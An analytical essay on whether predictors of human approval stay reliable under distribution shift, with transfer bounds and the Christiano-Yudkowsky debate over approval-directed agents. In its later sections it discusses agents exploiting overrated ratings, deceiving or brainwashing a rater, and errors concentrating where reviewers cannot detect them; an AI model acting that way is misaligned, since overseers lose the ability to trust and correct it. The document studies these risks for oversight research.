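You can trust a predictor in this sense even if it is not efficient. In *local trust*, an online essay that draws on the same paper, a forecaster named Alice gives the chance of rain as 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. Before hearing her forecast, you would put the chance at 40%. If you learn that her figure is at least 75%, yours becomes 75%, but if you learn that it is exactly 75%, yours becomes only 70%, so you can foresee that her 75% is too high. You would still do better to let her bet on your behalf than to bet on your own 40%, whatever the stakes. A comment under the essay describes a more extreme forecaster, who gives 60% whenever it is going to rain and 40% whenever it is not. Her errors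 are entirely foreseeable, but it would be a mistake to ignore her, because you can tell from her forecast whether it will rain.

In both examples, an overseer does better still if she hears the forecast, corrects it, and then decides for herself. She can correct only errors whose direction she knows. Alice at 75% is inefficient but well worth using. The efficient predictor at 70% gives the officer the best estimate available to her, but she still has good reason to call the reviewer.

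## When efficiency provably carries over, and with how much confidence

A short proof bounds how much efficiency a predictor can lose under covariate shift. The proof depends on which rules the developers tested in training, and the bound loosens as the mix of situations changes more.

### The transfer result

Let p(x) be the frequency of situation x in training and q(x) its frequency under the deployment distribution Q. The density ratio is w(x) = q(x)/p(x). When foreign bonds go from 2% of the asset buyer's cases in training to 40% in deployment, the ratio is 20 for the bonds and 60/98, or about 0.61, for everything else.

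Let m(x) be the average residual in situation x. Under a covariate shift m(x) stays the same, because neither the predictor nor the human's judgement of x has changed. The average product of a rule and the residual in deployment is therefore

E_Q[c·r] = Σ q(x)·c(x)·m(x) = Σ p(x)·w(x)·c(x)·m(x) = E_P[w·c·r].

The middle step replaces q(x) with p(x)·w(x), which works only if every situation in deployment also occurs in training.

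How well c tracks the residual in deployment thus depends on how well w·c tracked it in training. Rules in the test class must stay between −1 and 1, and w·c may not. But if w never exceeds some number B, then w·c/B does stay in that range. Suppose the test class C contains it. Efficiency in training to tolerance a then means that |E_P[(w·c/B)·r]| ≤ a, and multiplying by B gives

|E_Q[c·r]| ≤ B·a.

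If C contains w·c/B for every c in C, the predictor is efficient in deployment relative to C, with tolerance Ba. Since w averages 1 over the training distribution, B is at least 1, so the guarantee never gets tighter. For the asset buyer, B is 20, so a tolerance of 0.01 in training becomes 0.2 in deployment. The average product of the rule "foreign bonds are overrated" with the residual rises from 0.006 in training to 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.12 in deployment.

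The hardest condition to meet is that C contains w·c/B. This holds automatically if C includes every function of certain features and the mix changes only in how often each combination of those features occurs. For example, the guarantee covers an overseer whose rules can use any combination of asset class, country and price if only the proportions of those combinations change. The guarantee no longer applies if the share of sellers with something to hide also rises and none of the rules takes account of the seller. Side information counts as a feature, so both the rules and the density ratio have to include it. The human must also judge each combination of description and side information as before.

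Developers can test a larger class of rules than the overseer would think of, made up of the overseer's rules and reweighted versions of them. The result then also covers the overseer, even if the overseer doesn't know what a density ratio is.

### Universal adaptability

The result comes from a statistical problem studied in *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022). Analysts have outcomes for patients at one hospital and want to estimate the average outcome at others, where the patients differ. The usual method estimates how much more likely each kind of patient record is to come from the new hospital than from the first, and weights the first hospital's outcomes accordingly. The analysts must repeat this for every new hospital. Kim and colleagues instead train one predictor at the first hospital and average its predictions over the patient records of any other hospital.

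They call a predictor universally adaptable if, for any new population, the error of this average is at most slightly larger than the error of the best reweighting from a chosen family. Their main theorem derives this property from a condition on the first hospital's data alone. They call the condition multicalibration, but note that their version is the weaker one often called multiaccuracy, which is the same as efficiency to a tolerance. Accuracy at the first hospital does not generally guarantee adaptability. The adaptability is "universal" only relative to the chosen family of weights. If no member of the family comes close to the real shift, reweighting does badly, and the predictor may do just as badly.

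The average outcome of a population corresponds to a single rule, c(x) = 1, but an overseer has many rules. *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts* (Kern, Kim and Zhou, 2024) covers many rules at once, for predictors of how much a treatment will help each patient. It tests a predictor using products of two functions, one that picks out a subgroup and one that represents a possible density ratio. If the predictor passes to tolerance a, its bias on every subgroup rule stays within 2a for every population whose density ratios are in the tested class. The factor of 2 arises because a treatment effect is the difference between two predictions.

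*Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) restates the theory under weaker assumptions. Here, any non-negative function h in the class covers the shift that makes situations more frequent in proportion to h, with tolerance a/E[h]. Setting h = w/B gives E[h] = 1/B and recovers the bound Ba. Setting h to 1 for foreign bonds and 0 for everything else describes a deployment with only foreign bonds. The tolerance is then 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, which is also the average error on foreign bonds that would have made the predictor fail in training.

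A real shift will rarely match a function in the class exactly. Suppose that C contains v·c/B, where v is only an approximation of w. Then

E_Q[c·r] = E_P[v·c·r] + E_P[(w − v)·c·r].

The first term is at most Ba in absolute value. The second is at most the average of |w − v|, because c and r both lie between −1 and 1. Ye and Li's bounds include a similar term, as do the bounds in *HappyMap* (Deng, Dwork and Zhang, 2023) for ranges meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Enforcing a tighter tolerance does not shrink the second term. Developers need a class that contains a better approximation, and before deployment they can only guess which class does.

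### An overseer who can see the change and one who cannot

Suppose the research foundation's predictor estimates the score, from 0 to 1, that the reviewer would give each proposal. In training, 95% of proposals ask to renew an existing grant and 5% are first applications. The average residual is +0.01 on renewals and −0.19 on first applications, so the overall average is

0.95 × 0.01 − 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.

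The foundation then advertises widely, and half of the proposals are now first applications. The reviewer's standards have not changed, but the average residual has:

0.5 × 0.01 − 0.5 × 0.19 = −0.09.

The programme officer reads summaries that leave out whether a proposal is a renewal, and we assume nothing else in them reveals it. In training, all her rules had an average product of zero with the residual, so the predictor was perfectly efficient relative to her. After the shift, the rule "the estimate is too high" has an average product of 0.09 with the residual. The transfer result does not apply to her because the density ratio depends on a feature that her rules cannot use. Until new scores arrive, she has no more reason to think the estimates are too high than too low.

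A colleague who reads the full applications can use the rule "first applications are overrated". In training, the rule's average product with the residual was 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.0095, just inside a tolerance of 0.01. The density ratio for first applications is 0.50/0.05 = 10, so the bound after the shift is 0.1. The actual value is 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095, just under the bound. The guarantee holds, but it allows a tenfold loss of efficiency.

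As with the foreign bonds, the predictor passed in training only because first applications were rare. After the shift, correcting its predictions for them lowers the mean squared error by 0.018, ten times as much as in training. To have a tolerance of 0.01 in deployment, the foundation would have needed a tolerance of 0.001 in training, and the predictor would have failed that test.

Ye and Li found the same dependence on visible features in simulations. They generated data with two yes-or-no group labels and used rules to find and correct a predictor's average errors. The corrections hardly reduced the bias within groups when the rules could not use the labels, even if the rules were flexible decision trees. Treating the groups separately helped in most settings, even with just a constant correction for each group. When they tested shifts towards irregularly shaped subgroups that they had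 not built into the procedure, constant and linear rules made little difference, and trees did much better.

They advise building likely shifts into the test class when developers know them in advance, and otherwise using an expressive class such as trees. That seems sensible, though we cannot learn from simulated data how often a real shift follows a feature that nobody recorded. Kern and colleagues face a version of this problem with hidden differences between treated and untreated patients. They concede that they cannot verify from observational data alone that the class contains the necessary weights.

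### Choosing the candidate with the highest estimate

An approval-directed agent itself causes a distribution shift, because it takes the actions with the highest predicted ratings, which are not typical of the ones it considers. Suppose developers test the predictor on ordinary candidates, and in deployment the agent takes the best of k candidates drawn from the same distribution. The chosen candidate can belong to a given group only if at least one of the k candidates does, and the probability of that is at most k times the probability that a single candidate does. The density ratio is therefore at most k, however the agent chooses among the candidates.

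If the system chooses by predicted rating, the ratio is close to k for the very highest estimates and close to zero for most others. Because the ratio depends only on the estimate, the developers have to test rules that use the estimate, such as "anything above 0.9 is too high". If they test only rules about the proposals' content, every rule may pass and they may still learn nothing about the proposals the system chooses.

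Selection would do no harm if the residual averaged exactly zero at every value of the estimate. Cases with an estimate of 0.9 would then have outcomes averaging 0.9, whether or not they had been selected. A positive tolerance can let selection do harm. Suppose the predictor is right on average except in the top 1% of its estimates, where it is 0.4 too high. The rule that picks out these cases has an average product of 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 in training, so the predictor passes at a tolerance of 0.01. But the best of 100 candidates falls in the top 1% with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, so the winner is overrated by about 0.25 on average. The bound ka is 100 × 0.01 = 1 here, which every predictor satisfies.

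Ordinary noise can have the same effect. Suppose the reviewer would score each of 100 candidates at 0.5, and the predictor's estimate for each is 0.5 plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of the 100 errors is about 2.5 standard deviations above zero on average, so the winner's estimate is about 0.75, or 0.25 too high. The overestimate is about 0.15 with 10 candidates and about 0.32 with 1,000. It grows far more slowly than k here, but could grow faster if extreme errors were more likely.

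An overseer who understands selection can foresee the direction of this error before seeing any verdict on a winner. She could lower the winning estimates, unless the predictor already adjusts for selection, but its adjustment may be wrong. A predictor can be correctly calibrated on a varied training mix, where a high estimate usually reflects real merit, but it will overrate the winner among near-equal candidates, where the highest estimate mostly reflects luck. Developers can avoid part of the problem by testing on winners from realistic sets of candidates, because the tests then include the selection too.

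### How much confidence testing buys

The tolerance a refers to averages over the whole training distribution, which developers can only estimate from a sample of human judgements. Suppose they collect 10,000 judgements on randomly chosen training cases, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4. For a rule that makes a confident guess on every case, the 95% margin of error on the average product is

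1.96 × 0.4 / √10,000 ≈ 0.008.

If the measured average is zero, they can reasonably take 0.008 as the tolerance for that rule. When B is 10, the transfer result raises this to 0.08. The table shows how quickly the figure grows and how many tests would bring it down to 0.05.

| Largest density ratio, B | Deployment bound from 10,000 tests | Tests needed for a bound of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 250 |
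| 2 | 0.016 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 25,000 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 98,000 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 2.5 million |

The number of tests grows with the square of B, and each test requires a person's considered judgement. At ten consultations a day, as in the example of Christiano's scheme, collecting 10,000 judgements would take nearly three years.

The margin also applies to only one rule, chosen in advance. If developers want 95% confidence for 1,000 rules together, a standard correction roughly doubles the margin to 0.016. For a million rules, the margin rises only to about 0.022. Ye and Li likewise find that the sample their procedure needs grows with the complexity of the class and with 1/a².

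These figures are pessimistic if the developers know the new mix. When only a few kinds of case have become much more common, the reweighted rule w·c/B is close to zero on most cases, so its average is less noisy than that of a rule with large values everywhere. In the foundation's example, if we assume the same spread of residuals for both kinds of proposal, the 95% margin on the average residual after the shift is about 0.018 instead of 0.08. The 10,000 training judgements then give an estimate about as precise as 1,900 judgements from the new mix would. Before deployment, though, developers often don't know the new mix and have to rely on the looser bound.

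The sample must also be random. Prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human ratings to correct a model's predictions on a larger set, has the same requirement. According to *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the method and its extensions assume that both sets come from the same distribution, and that whether someone completes a rating doesn't depend on the rater or the text. If the foundation's reviewer puts off the hardest proposals and never returns to them, the tests measure the predictor's performance on the easier ones.

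The 95% confidence accounts only for sampling error. It does not include the chance that B is larger than the developers assumed, that the shift follows a feature outside the test class, or that the human's judgement has changed. Nobody has a formula for those probabilities, and in a new setting they may well matter more than sampling error.

A guarantee that accuracy will carry over requires much more. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proves that a predictor stays close to the best possible mean squared error under every covered covariate shift if it passes a strong form of the test for a rich enough class. To guarantee that a predictor with ten distinct estimates stays within 0.03 of the best possible error, the theorem requires a tolerance of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, measured as a squared error, which no realistic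 number of human judgements could confirm. A predictor might do well without meeting this sufficient condition, but testing could not establish its accuracy by this route.

### New situations and changed judgements

The transfer result doesn't cover situations that never occur in training, such as the foundation's proposals for laboratory buildings, because their density ratio is infinite. Very rare situations cause nearly the same problem. An average product can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once B reaches 1/a, which is 125 for a tolerance of 0.008. If 10,000 random tests include no building proposals, developers can be 95% confident that such proposals make up less than about 0.03% of the training distribution. If they then make up 5% of deployment, the density ratio is probably above 160.

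The guarantee for familiar cases still holds when deployment includes a few new ones. If the bound for the familiar cases is 0.08 and 5% of deployment cases are entirely new, the average product over all cases is at most 0.95 × 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.126. This bound is not very reassuring if the new cases have the highest stakes, because any error is possible on those.

Under a judgement shift, an extra term appears. Let d(x) be the change in the human's average judgement of description x. Then

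E_Q[c·r] = E_P[w·c·r] + E_Q[c·d].

Training data can limit the first term but not the second, which depends on judgements the overseer had not yet formed during training. When the legal scandal lowered the overseer's ratings from 0.8 to 0.3, d was −0.5 for those purchases. If the predictor had been exactly right about them before, it now overrates each one by 0.5, and more training tests would not have reduced this error.

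Wu and colleagues extend the theory to such shifts by letting test functions depend on the verdict y as well as the description x. The density ratio then compares how often each pair of description and verdict occurs, and the substitution in the original proof works for any shift that introduces no new pairs. They prove that if a predictor passes for every such ratio, to a tolerance α on their squared measure, relabelling its estimates cannot lower its mean squared error by more than 2√α in any covered deployment. If α is 0.0001, that limit is 0.02. An overseer would then gain very little from the rule "confident estimates are too confident", though rules that use anything besides the estimate could still work.

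The drawback is that a suitable predictor may not exist when rules can depend on the verdict. If rules depend only on the description, a predictor that always gives the human's true average judgement passes every test. But if one of the test functions is the verdict itself, the predictor has to match every individual verdict exactly, which is impossible if the human is at all inconsistent. Wu and colleagues show that passing for a given set of environments amounts to relying on features whose relation to the verdict is the same in all of them. Suppose one reviewer likes long proposals and another dislikes them. A predictor that must work for both has to ignore length, so it loses any accuracy that length would have added for either reviewer.

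Developers also have to decide beforehand which changes in judgement to cover. They could collect verdicts from several reviewers, or from the same reviewer in different years, and require the predictor to pass against each set of verdicts. This still wouldn't cover a change caused by a scandal that nobody expected.

### Predictors that training cannot tell apart

These limits stem from a more general problem. A training process can yield many predictors that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently in deployment. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

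On the foundation's proposals, the existing predictor has an average residual of +0.01 for renewals and −0.19 for first applications. Suppose a hypothetical second predictor has averages of −0.01 and +0.19, with the same spread around them. In training, both have an overall average residual of zero and the same mean squared error. But when half of the proposals are first applications, one overrates proposals by 0.09 on average and the other underrates them by 0.09.

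The officer cannot tell renewals from first applications, so she can't know which predictor the foundation has. If she considers the possible predictors equally likely, her best guess about the average residual after the shift is zero, and she has no reason to adjust the estimates. The predictor is then efficient in Yudkowsky's informal sense but not by the exact definition, because either the rule "too high" or the rule "too low" would improve the estimates, but she can't tell which. Underspecification therefore weakens the guarantee but also helps keep the errors unforeseeable.

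Testing the right rules reduces the problem. If two predictors both pass the tests for a class of rules that covers the shift, to tolerance a, then for any rule c in the class, the average of c(x) times the difference between their estimates is at most 2Ba in deployment. At a tolerance of 0.001, a test that separates renewals from first applications would have rejected both of the foundation's predictors. No such test exists for the laboratory buildings. Two predictors could agree on every proposal in training and still give 0.95 and 0.05 to the same building, so any confidence in one of them has to rest on how it was likely to generalise.

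## Whether a capable enough predictor stays efficient everywhere

A predictor's ability is one reason to expect it to generalise well. If it reasons better than its overseer, it should catch any mistake the overseer would catch, in new situations as well as familiar ones. Developers with a capable enough predictor would then have little need for density ratios or test classes.

### The argument from ability

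Yudkowsky's example of the star summarizes the argument, which has two premises. The predictor keeps no bias that it knows of, and it can use any reasoning that would let the overseer foresee an error. It follows that the overseer can't foresee any of the predictor's errors. Neither premise is limited to a training distribution, so the conclusion covers every situation.

An unsigned comment under the Arbital article turns this into a short proof by contradiction. The commenter assumes that an AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew of. The commenter also assumes that superintelligences are by definition better than humans at predicting the residual errors in their own predictions. Suppose that humans can predict some error of a superintelligence. Then the superintelligence can predict it as well, so it knows of a bias that it has not corrected, which contradicts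 the assumption that it has no such bias. (The comment ends by concluding that a superintelligence "cannot be efficient at any task", an obvious slip for the opposite.)

The proof works only if the superintelligence can predict every error that a human can, not just if it predicts better on average. In ARC's small example, the predictor was better than the overseer at estimating Y, but the overseer knew u and could calculate the predictor's error exactly, while the predictor could only guess that its error was zero. Amateurs have likewise beaten superhuman Go programs by exploiting a particular weakness. If we defined a superintelligence as something that is never worse than a human at predicting its own errors, we would have to show that people can't foresee a real system's errors, which the proof was supposed to establish, before we could call that system a superintelligence.

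Another unsigned comment on the page takes being epistemically efficient relative to someone to mean being roughly "smarter in every way" than that person, and notes that people usually discuss systems that are smarter in some ways. A reply calls efficiency "an extremely plausible thing to expect given enough raw cognitive power", but concedes that it is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. A near-future predictor of human judgement will probably be smarter than its overseer in only some ways, so each premise needs checking.

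The exact definition helps show what ability can and can't do. Suppose the product of the residual and one of the overseer's rules, c, averages 0.1 in deployment. To remove this error, the predictor has to compute c(x), determine that the average is positive, and add the correction to its estimate. Ability clearly helps the predictor compute c(x). But the sign of the average depends on the person and the world, and whether the predictor applies the correction depends on how developers built it.

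### Errors that the predictor could correct but does not

People can know about a mistake for years without anyone correcting it. Arbital notes that a company's share price often rises as soon as it fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that many traders had long considered a mistake. The mistake persisted because the traders could not profit by correcting it themselves.

A trained predictor can have a similar problem. Its developers rewarded it for matching past verdicts, not for finding its own biases. Suppose the foundation's predictor is a language model that has read a lot about charities. If the programme officer asked it whether reviewers of research grants like to pay for buildings, it might well say no. But no past proposal was for a building, so training never penalised it for relying on the applicants' eminence. It may still give a proposal for a new laboratory a 0.95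 chance of approval, even though it has the knowledge to correct that estimate. The officer could ask the model to criticise each estimate before she relies on it, and a more capable model would probably give better criticism. But nobody would have checked those criticisms on new kinds of proposal either.

Many predictors also can't learn from their mistakes in deployment. Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, and developers usually leave them fixed afterwards. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that a model that has discussed a topic in one conversation normally has no memory of it in the next. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. Within a single conversation, though, models can learn a new notation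 or pattern from a few examples.

A predictor with fixed weights can therefore still adapt if developers add recent verdicts to its input. A dozen rejections of expensive proposals, listed with their budgets, might be enough to convey the foundation's new budget ceiling. It is less clear that this would work for a change that involves new concepts. Steven Byrnes, who studies the alignment of brain-like AI, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that it would not. He imagines training a language model on data with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its input. He predicts that the model would fail at tricky questions that go beyond the textbooks.

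Byrnes's reason is that the model produces each word by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, and its weights don't change as it does so. Concepts build on one another, so nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices. Byrnes thinks the model has too few layers to build the whole chain of concepts from nothing for each word. A student who spends weeks with the same books changes as she reads, so she doesn't have to start again with each sentence.

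A commenter replied that the model could write itself notes explaining each concept in a form it can absorb quickly, and that reinforcement learning could train it to write better ones. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this. According to Byrnes, nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so the question is open.

This matters most for a predictor of judgements when the human's thinking develops. Suppose the foundation's reviewer spends a year on projects that combine archaeology with genetics and forms new ideas about what makes them coherent. The predictor may not be able to infer those ideas from a list of recent verdicts, and an officer who has discussed them with the reviewer could then foresee some of the predictor's errors. Arbital makes the more general point that people will sometimes predict better than the agent if the truth is sometimes a hypothesis that people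 can consider but the agent cannot.

### The ten barrels

The overseer may also reason from facts that the predictor does not have. Yudkowsky gave Christiano an example in December 2015. A human had said "red" at each of the first nine barrels, so the AI, which could not look inside, predicted "red" again at the tenth, but the balls in it were white.

If the AI starts by treating every proportion of red barrels as equally likely, then after nine red ones, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91, that the tenth is red. If that starting assumption is right, the human will say "red" at 10 of every 11 such barrels. The estimate is 1/11 too low for those ten and 10/11 too high for the other one, so the errors average zero. The mean squared error is 10/121, or about 0.08, and nobody can reduce it using only the nine answers, though a human can eliminate it by looking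 into the barrel.

Whether a prediction is reasonable given past data depends only on the predictor and the data, but whether it is efficient relative to a particular human also depends on what that human knows. The AI's guess was reasonable, but it was not efficient relative to the human who had looked. Conversely, a predictor that ignored all earlier answers and always said 0.5 would be unreasonable, but if red and white barrels were equally common overall, it would still be efficient relative to an overseer who had seen neither the answers nor the barrels.

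Greater ability would not have helped the AI, because nine earlier answers do not determine the colour of a hidden ball. The analogy with markets has the same limit. Arbital dismisses any claimed secret method for predicting large price changes from public information, but an insider who knows of a planned takeover may easily foresee such a change.

If the barrels were real, developers could install a camera, but Yudkowsky meant their contents to represent "philosophical" degrees of freedom, questions on which different answers could each survive careful reflection. His examples elsewhere in the exchange include people's values and their reluctance to give everything away to a blackmailer. A person's answers to nine such questions may not determine their answer to the tenth. Yudkowsky thought a predictor might achieve complete coverage if it could examine a programmer's brain in molecular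 detail, though this might involve "mindcrime", which means harming conscious minds that the predictor simulates in the process. Examining the brain this way would amount to giving the predictor the side information.

Christiano replies that a predictor only has to recognise that it is uncertain about a new case, for instance because several hypotheses that fit the record disagree about it. It doesn't have to get the case right the first time. In the barrel example, an AI that reports 0.91 should ask the human whenever a wrong guess would be more than eleven times as bad as the trouble of asking.

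This is a good answer if the 0.91 is right, but that figure came from the starting assumption. An AI that began by assuming all ten barrels match would be certain of red and would never ask. Christiano acknowledged that predictions about people depend partly on the predictor's prior assumptions, and ability alone does not guarantee good ones.

The argument from ability therefore supports a narrower conclusion than intended. A more capable predictor should make fewer of the errors that an overseer could foresee using facts and concepts the predictor also has, provided that something gets it to apply what it knows. The argument gives no reason to expect the predictor to be efficient relative to an overseer who has observed facts the predictor lacks.

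### Whether mispredictions would be catastrophic

Christiano thinks most of the predictor's errors would be mild, so he does not need it to be efficient everywhere. He compares a system that consults people with a copy that usually acts on predictions of their answers instead. His "weak claim" is that the copy will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original system also fails catastrophically. His "strong claim" is that, if the human behaves sensibly, an inaccurate prediction can cause a catastrophe only if it "seems obviously and badly wrong".

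Yudkowsky accepted the weak claim on certain conditions, one of which is that the human's behaviour stays the same. In the original system, a person who answers the hundredth question has already answered the other 99. In the copy, the system has predicted those answers, so the person lacks that experience and may answer the hundredth question differently. The design itself would then have caused a judgement shift.

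If the strong claim is true, a predictor with no errors that its overseer could foresee would never make a catastrophic misprediction, because an overseer who examined one would see at once that it was wrong, and in which direction. But efficiency to a tolerance does not rule out such errors. In Christiano's example of machines that make a million decisions a day, an absurd prediction in one case out of a million would happen about once a day, yet it would change the average product for any rule by at most 0.000001.

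Christiano argues that such predictions should be rare. In Arbital's *Act-based agents*, he writes that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that a user would not approve of an action that kills them. He pictures the correct interpretation of a person's wishes at the centre of a "massive crater" of good-enough ones. An agent with any of these interpretations will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which will eventually correct its other misunderstandings.

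According to Christiano, Yudkowsky objects that a predictor might generalise badly from ordinary decisions. It might conclude that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, then apply its own version of that theory to an extreme case and predict approval for something irreversible. Christiano thinks such a theory would fail long before the extreme case because, taken literally, it reproduces almost no human decisions. A useful predictor also has to account for what people say. People have discussed this mistake, and a predictor needs little insight to infer that someone who calls X a catastrophic mistake will not choose X.

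This seems persuasive for dangers that people have already described, but it is weaker for a question like the tenth barrel, which the record doesn't settle. Yudkowsky's main reservation about the strong claim concerns the same gap. A prediction can look sensible to a good modeller who has only the past data and still be obviously wrong to the human. The predictor can't catch these cases by relying on its own sense of what is obvious, and he considers them the reason to keep humans involved. For him, a good enough prediction has to be "really actually accurate".

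Christiano also argued that most prediction errors would not be malignant. He worried most about machines skilfully pursuing goals that nobody wants, and he saw no reason why misjudging a person should usually lead to that. More often the system would do something its user didn't quite want, and the user would correct it. He set aside one exception, in which a predictor expects to be in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the human. It might then make absurd predictions about what the "human" will say.

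### Small omissions over many rounds

Predictions might lead to catastrophe even if no single one is badly wrong. Yudkowsky imagines something important that a human would say in at least 1 out of 100 rounds of instructions. In any given round, the human will most likely not say it. A system that always proceeds on the most likely prediction will therefore leave it out of all 100 rounds, which could be catastrophic.

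Suppose the human has an independent 1% chance of raising the point in each round. The human would stay silent for 100 rounds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and for 1,000 rounds with probability about 0.00004. But the system treats the most likely answer in each round as if the human had given it, so its version of the human never raises the point. The fault lies in that step, because a predictor that puts the chance at 1% in every round is exactly right, and no overseer could improve its estimates without further information.

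Drawing each answer at random from the predicted probabilities would fix this example, because the point would come up about once in 100 rounds. Christiano suggested a different safeguard, a classifier that flags any instruction with a 1% chance of drawing a vigorous objection from the human. But Yudkowsky also considered a gradual decline over a million rounds. If the chance of an objection is one in a million in each round, a real human would have about a 63% chance of objecting at least once, and Christiano's classifier would flag nothing. Random draws could still work, but only if the predictor's one-in-a-million estimates were about right, and developers would need millions of human judgements to check them.

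Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a human who had stayed silent for 99 rounds would very probably speak up in the last one, so predicting silence then would be a large and noticeable error. He thought a system that only partly understood people might make that error anyway, and there may be no last round.

He suspected a broader disagreement behind this one, though he admitted he might be caricaturing it. He thought that building a safe superintelligence was at least as hard as building a space shuttle that one O-ring at the wrong temperature could destroy, and that Christiano did not share his sense that enough minor faults add up to disaster. Christiano's view was that small errors shrink over time because the user keeps correcting them. Which view is more accurate probably depends on whether the user finds out about the errors.

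### Searching for high ratings

Ryan Carey raised a different objection in a comment under Arbital's *Act-based agents*. He agreed that actions close to good ones might also be good if the agent draws its actions from a distribution like that of human behaviour. A quantilizer does roughly this by picking at random from the better part of such a distribution instead of taking the single best option. But he argued that an optimising agent may find an action that scores higher than anything its designers imagined, or that meets their criterion in an extreme and harmful way.

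His point weakens the claim that a crude model of people is enough. A predictor that wildly overrates one candidate action in a million would look nearly perfect on a random sample. But an agent that compares ten million candidates would come across about ten of these overrated actions, and it would tend to choose one of them because of the error. Selection inflates the winning estimate in the same way when the errors are ordinary noise. The crater describes a typical point near the centre, so it doesn't describe the unusual points that the agent searches for.

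Christiano's defenders can reply that an agent which acts on approval should not be searching for such errors. As Issa Rice understands Christiano's answer in *Possibility of act-based agents*, if approval also governs the agent's internal steps, the agent won't try to exploit errors in the ratings, because the human would disapprove of the attempt. This helps if the predictor correctly judges which internal steps the human would reject. Rice also quotes a sceptic who doubts that the scheme avoids maximising a score unless someone specifies the mathematics that would replace maximisation.

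Search can also find actions that the human would mistakenly approve. Yudkowsky described an agent that correctly predicts that its overseer will approve a plan that kills them. The predictor makes no error, so it is efficient relative to everyone. Under Christiano's weak claim, this counts as a failure of the original system. *MONA*, a training method that draws on Christiano's proposals, addresses part of the problem by rewarding an agent only for actions that a human predicts will be valuable. It gives the agent no incentive to use strategies that make no sense to people, but the human's predictions can still be wrong.

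*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a related argument about AI systems that do alignment research. Human researchers make undetected errors too, but developers optimise AI research more strongly for human approval, so its remaining errors should be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper adds that AI agents may make "alien mistakes", unlike those reviewers are used to finding in human work.

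If the same thing happens to a predictor, training will make it more efficient relative to its reviewers by removing the errors they can see and leaving the rest. The reviewers will then find that they can't foresee its errors, but will have learned very little about how large the errors are.

### The return to approval in 2026

Byrnes returned to approval-directed agents in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's approach to building such agents. Byrnes does not think IDA would work well, but he still finds the basic idea of approval-directed agents promising, and he explains it with an argument from Abram Demski. An agent that tries to get high ratings from a human has an incentive to deceive or brainwash that human, whereas an agent that judges its plans by what the human thinks of them now will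 reject brainwashing, because the human currently disapproves of it.

Such an agent would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations, so no human could inspect every plan. It would need a learned substitute for the human, which is effectively a predictor. Byrnes asks what happens when the substitute "comes apart from the ground truth", but doesn't claim to have an answer.

He also points out that the human may not understand the plans. An AI that works on futuristic nanotechnology might consider exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up, which its supervisor would not understand. A predictor could still estimate what the supervisor would say. It might easily be efficient relative to the supervisor, because the supervisor can't foresee the direction of any error, but the predicted verdict would be of little use.

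Byrnes does offer an example of something similar that works in people. Suppose Alex takes pride in his honesty because he admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but he doesn't want to trick Hugh into giving it, because when he considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled. Alex evaluates his plans by how he imagines Hugh would react, and this steers him away from deceiving Hugh.

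The example suggests that an intelligent agent can act on imagined approval, although Byrnes admits that other motives may outweigh it. It gives less support to the idea that the imagined judge stays accurate. Byrnes notes that the effect depends on Alex's beliefs about Hugh, who may not value honesty at all. A commenter raised the corresponding problem for AI, that no feedback loop corrects imagined approval if it diverges from what is good. The rare consultations in Christiano's original scheme would provide some feedback about what the human says, but not about whether the human is right.

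### What each side would need to show

Researchers could test the argument from ability by leaving one whole kind of situation out of training and asking overseers to bet on the direction of the predictor's errors in that situation. They could then repeat the test with more capable predictors. It would be good evidence for the argument if even overseers who knew the human well gradually lost their advantage. If their advantage stopped shrinking before disappearing, that would suggest the predictor lacked information rather than ability.

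Christiano could accept many foreseeable errors if a fairly crude model of people reliably caught the dangerous ones, even when an agent was searching for high ratings. An ordinary mistake on a hard case would not count heavily against him, but a single confident and disastrous misprediction would if it came from a predictor with an excellent record and the crude model missed it. Carey's objection would be stronger if dangerous errors became more common as the agent searched more widely, and weaker if the crude model still caught them reliably.

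Christiano saw the dispute as an empirical question about which problems are hard to learn. In a comment on Arbital, Yudkowsky worried that the evidence might come too late. If a small model learned a concept perfectly, Yudkowsky would object that the test problems were the same as the training problems. Christiano could answer that a superhuman system would generalise across larger differences just as well. Yudkowsky responded that such a test leaves out "the mission-critical part of the assumption", namely whether the system generalises that far.

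## What cases and experiments show

Most of the evidence is about systems that predict something other than human judgement, such as who will win a game of Go or how many people have flu. These cases can still show whether accuracy or efficiency changed when the situation changed, and relative to which observers.

### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. It also estimates its chance of winning at every position, so we can treat it as a predictor whose residual is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the estimate. It learned by playing against itself, so its training mainly covered positions that arise between two copies of KataGo.

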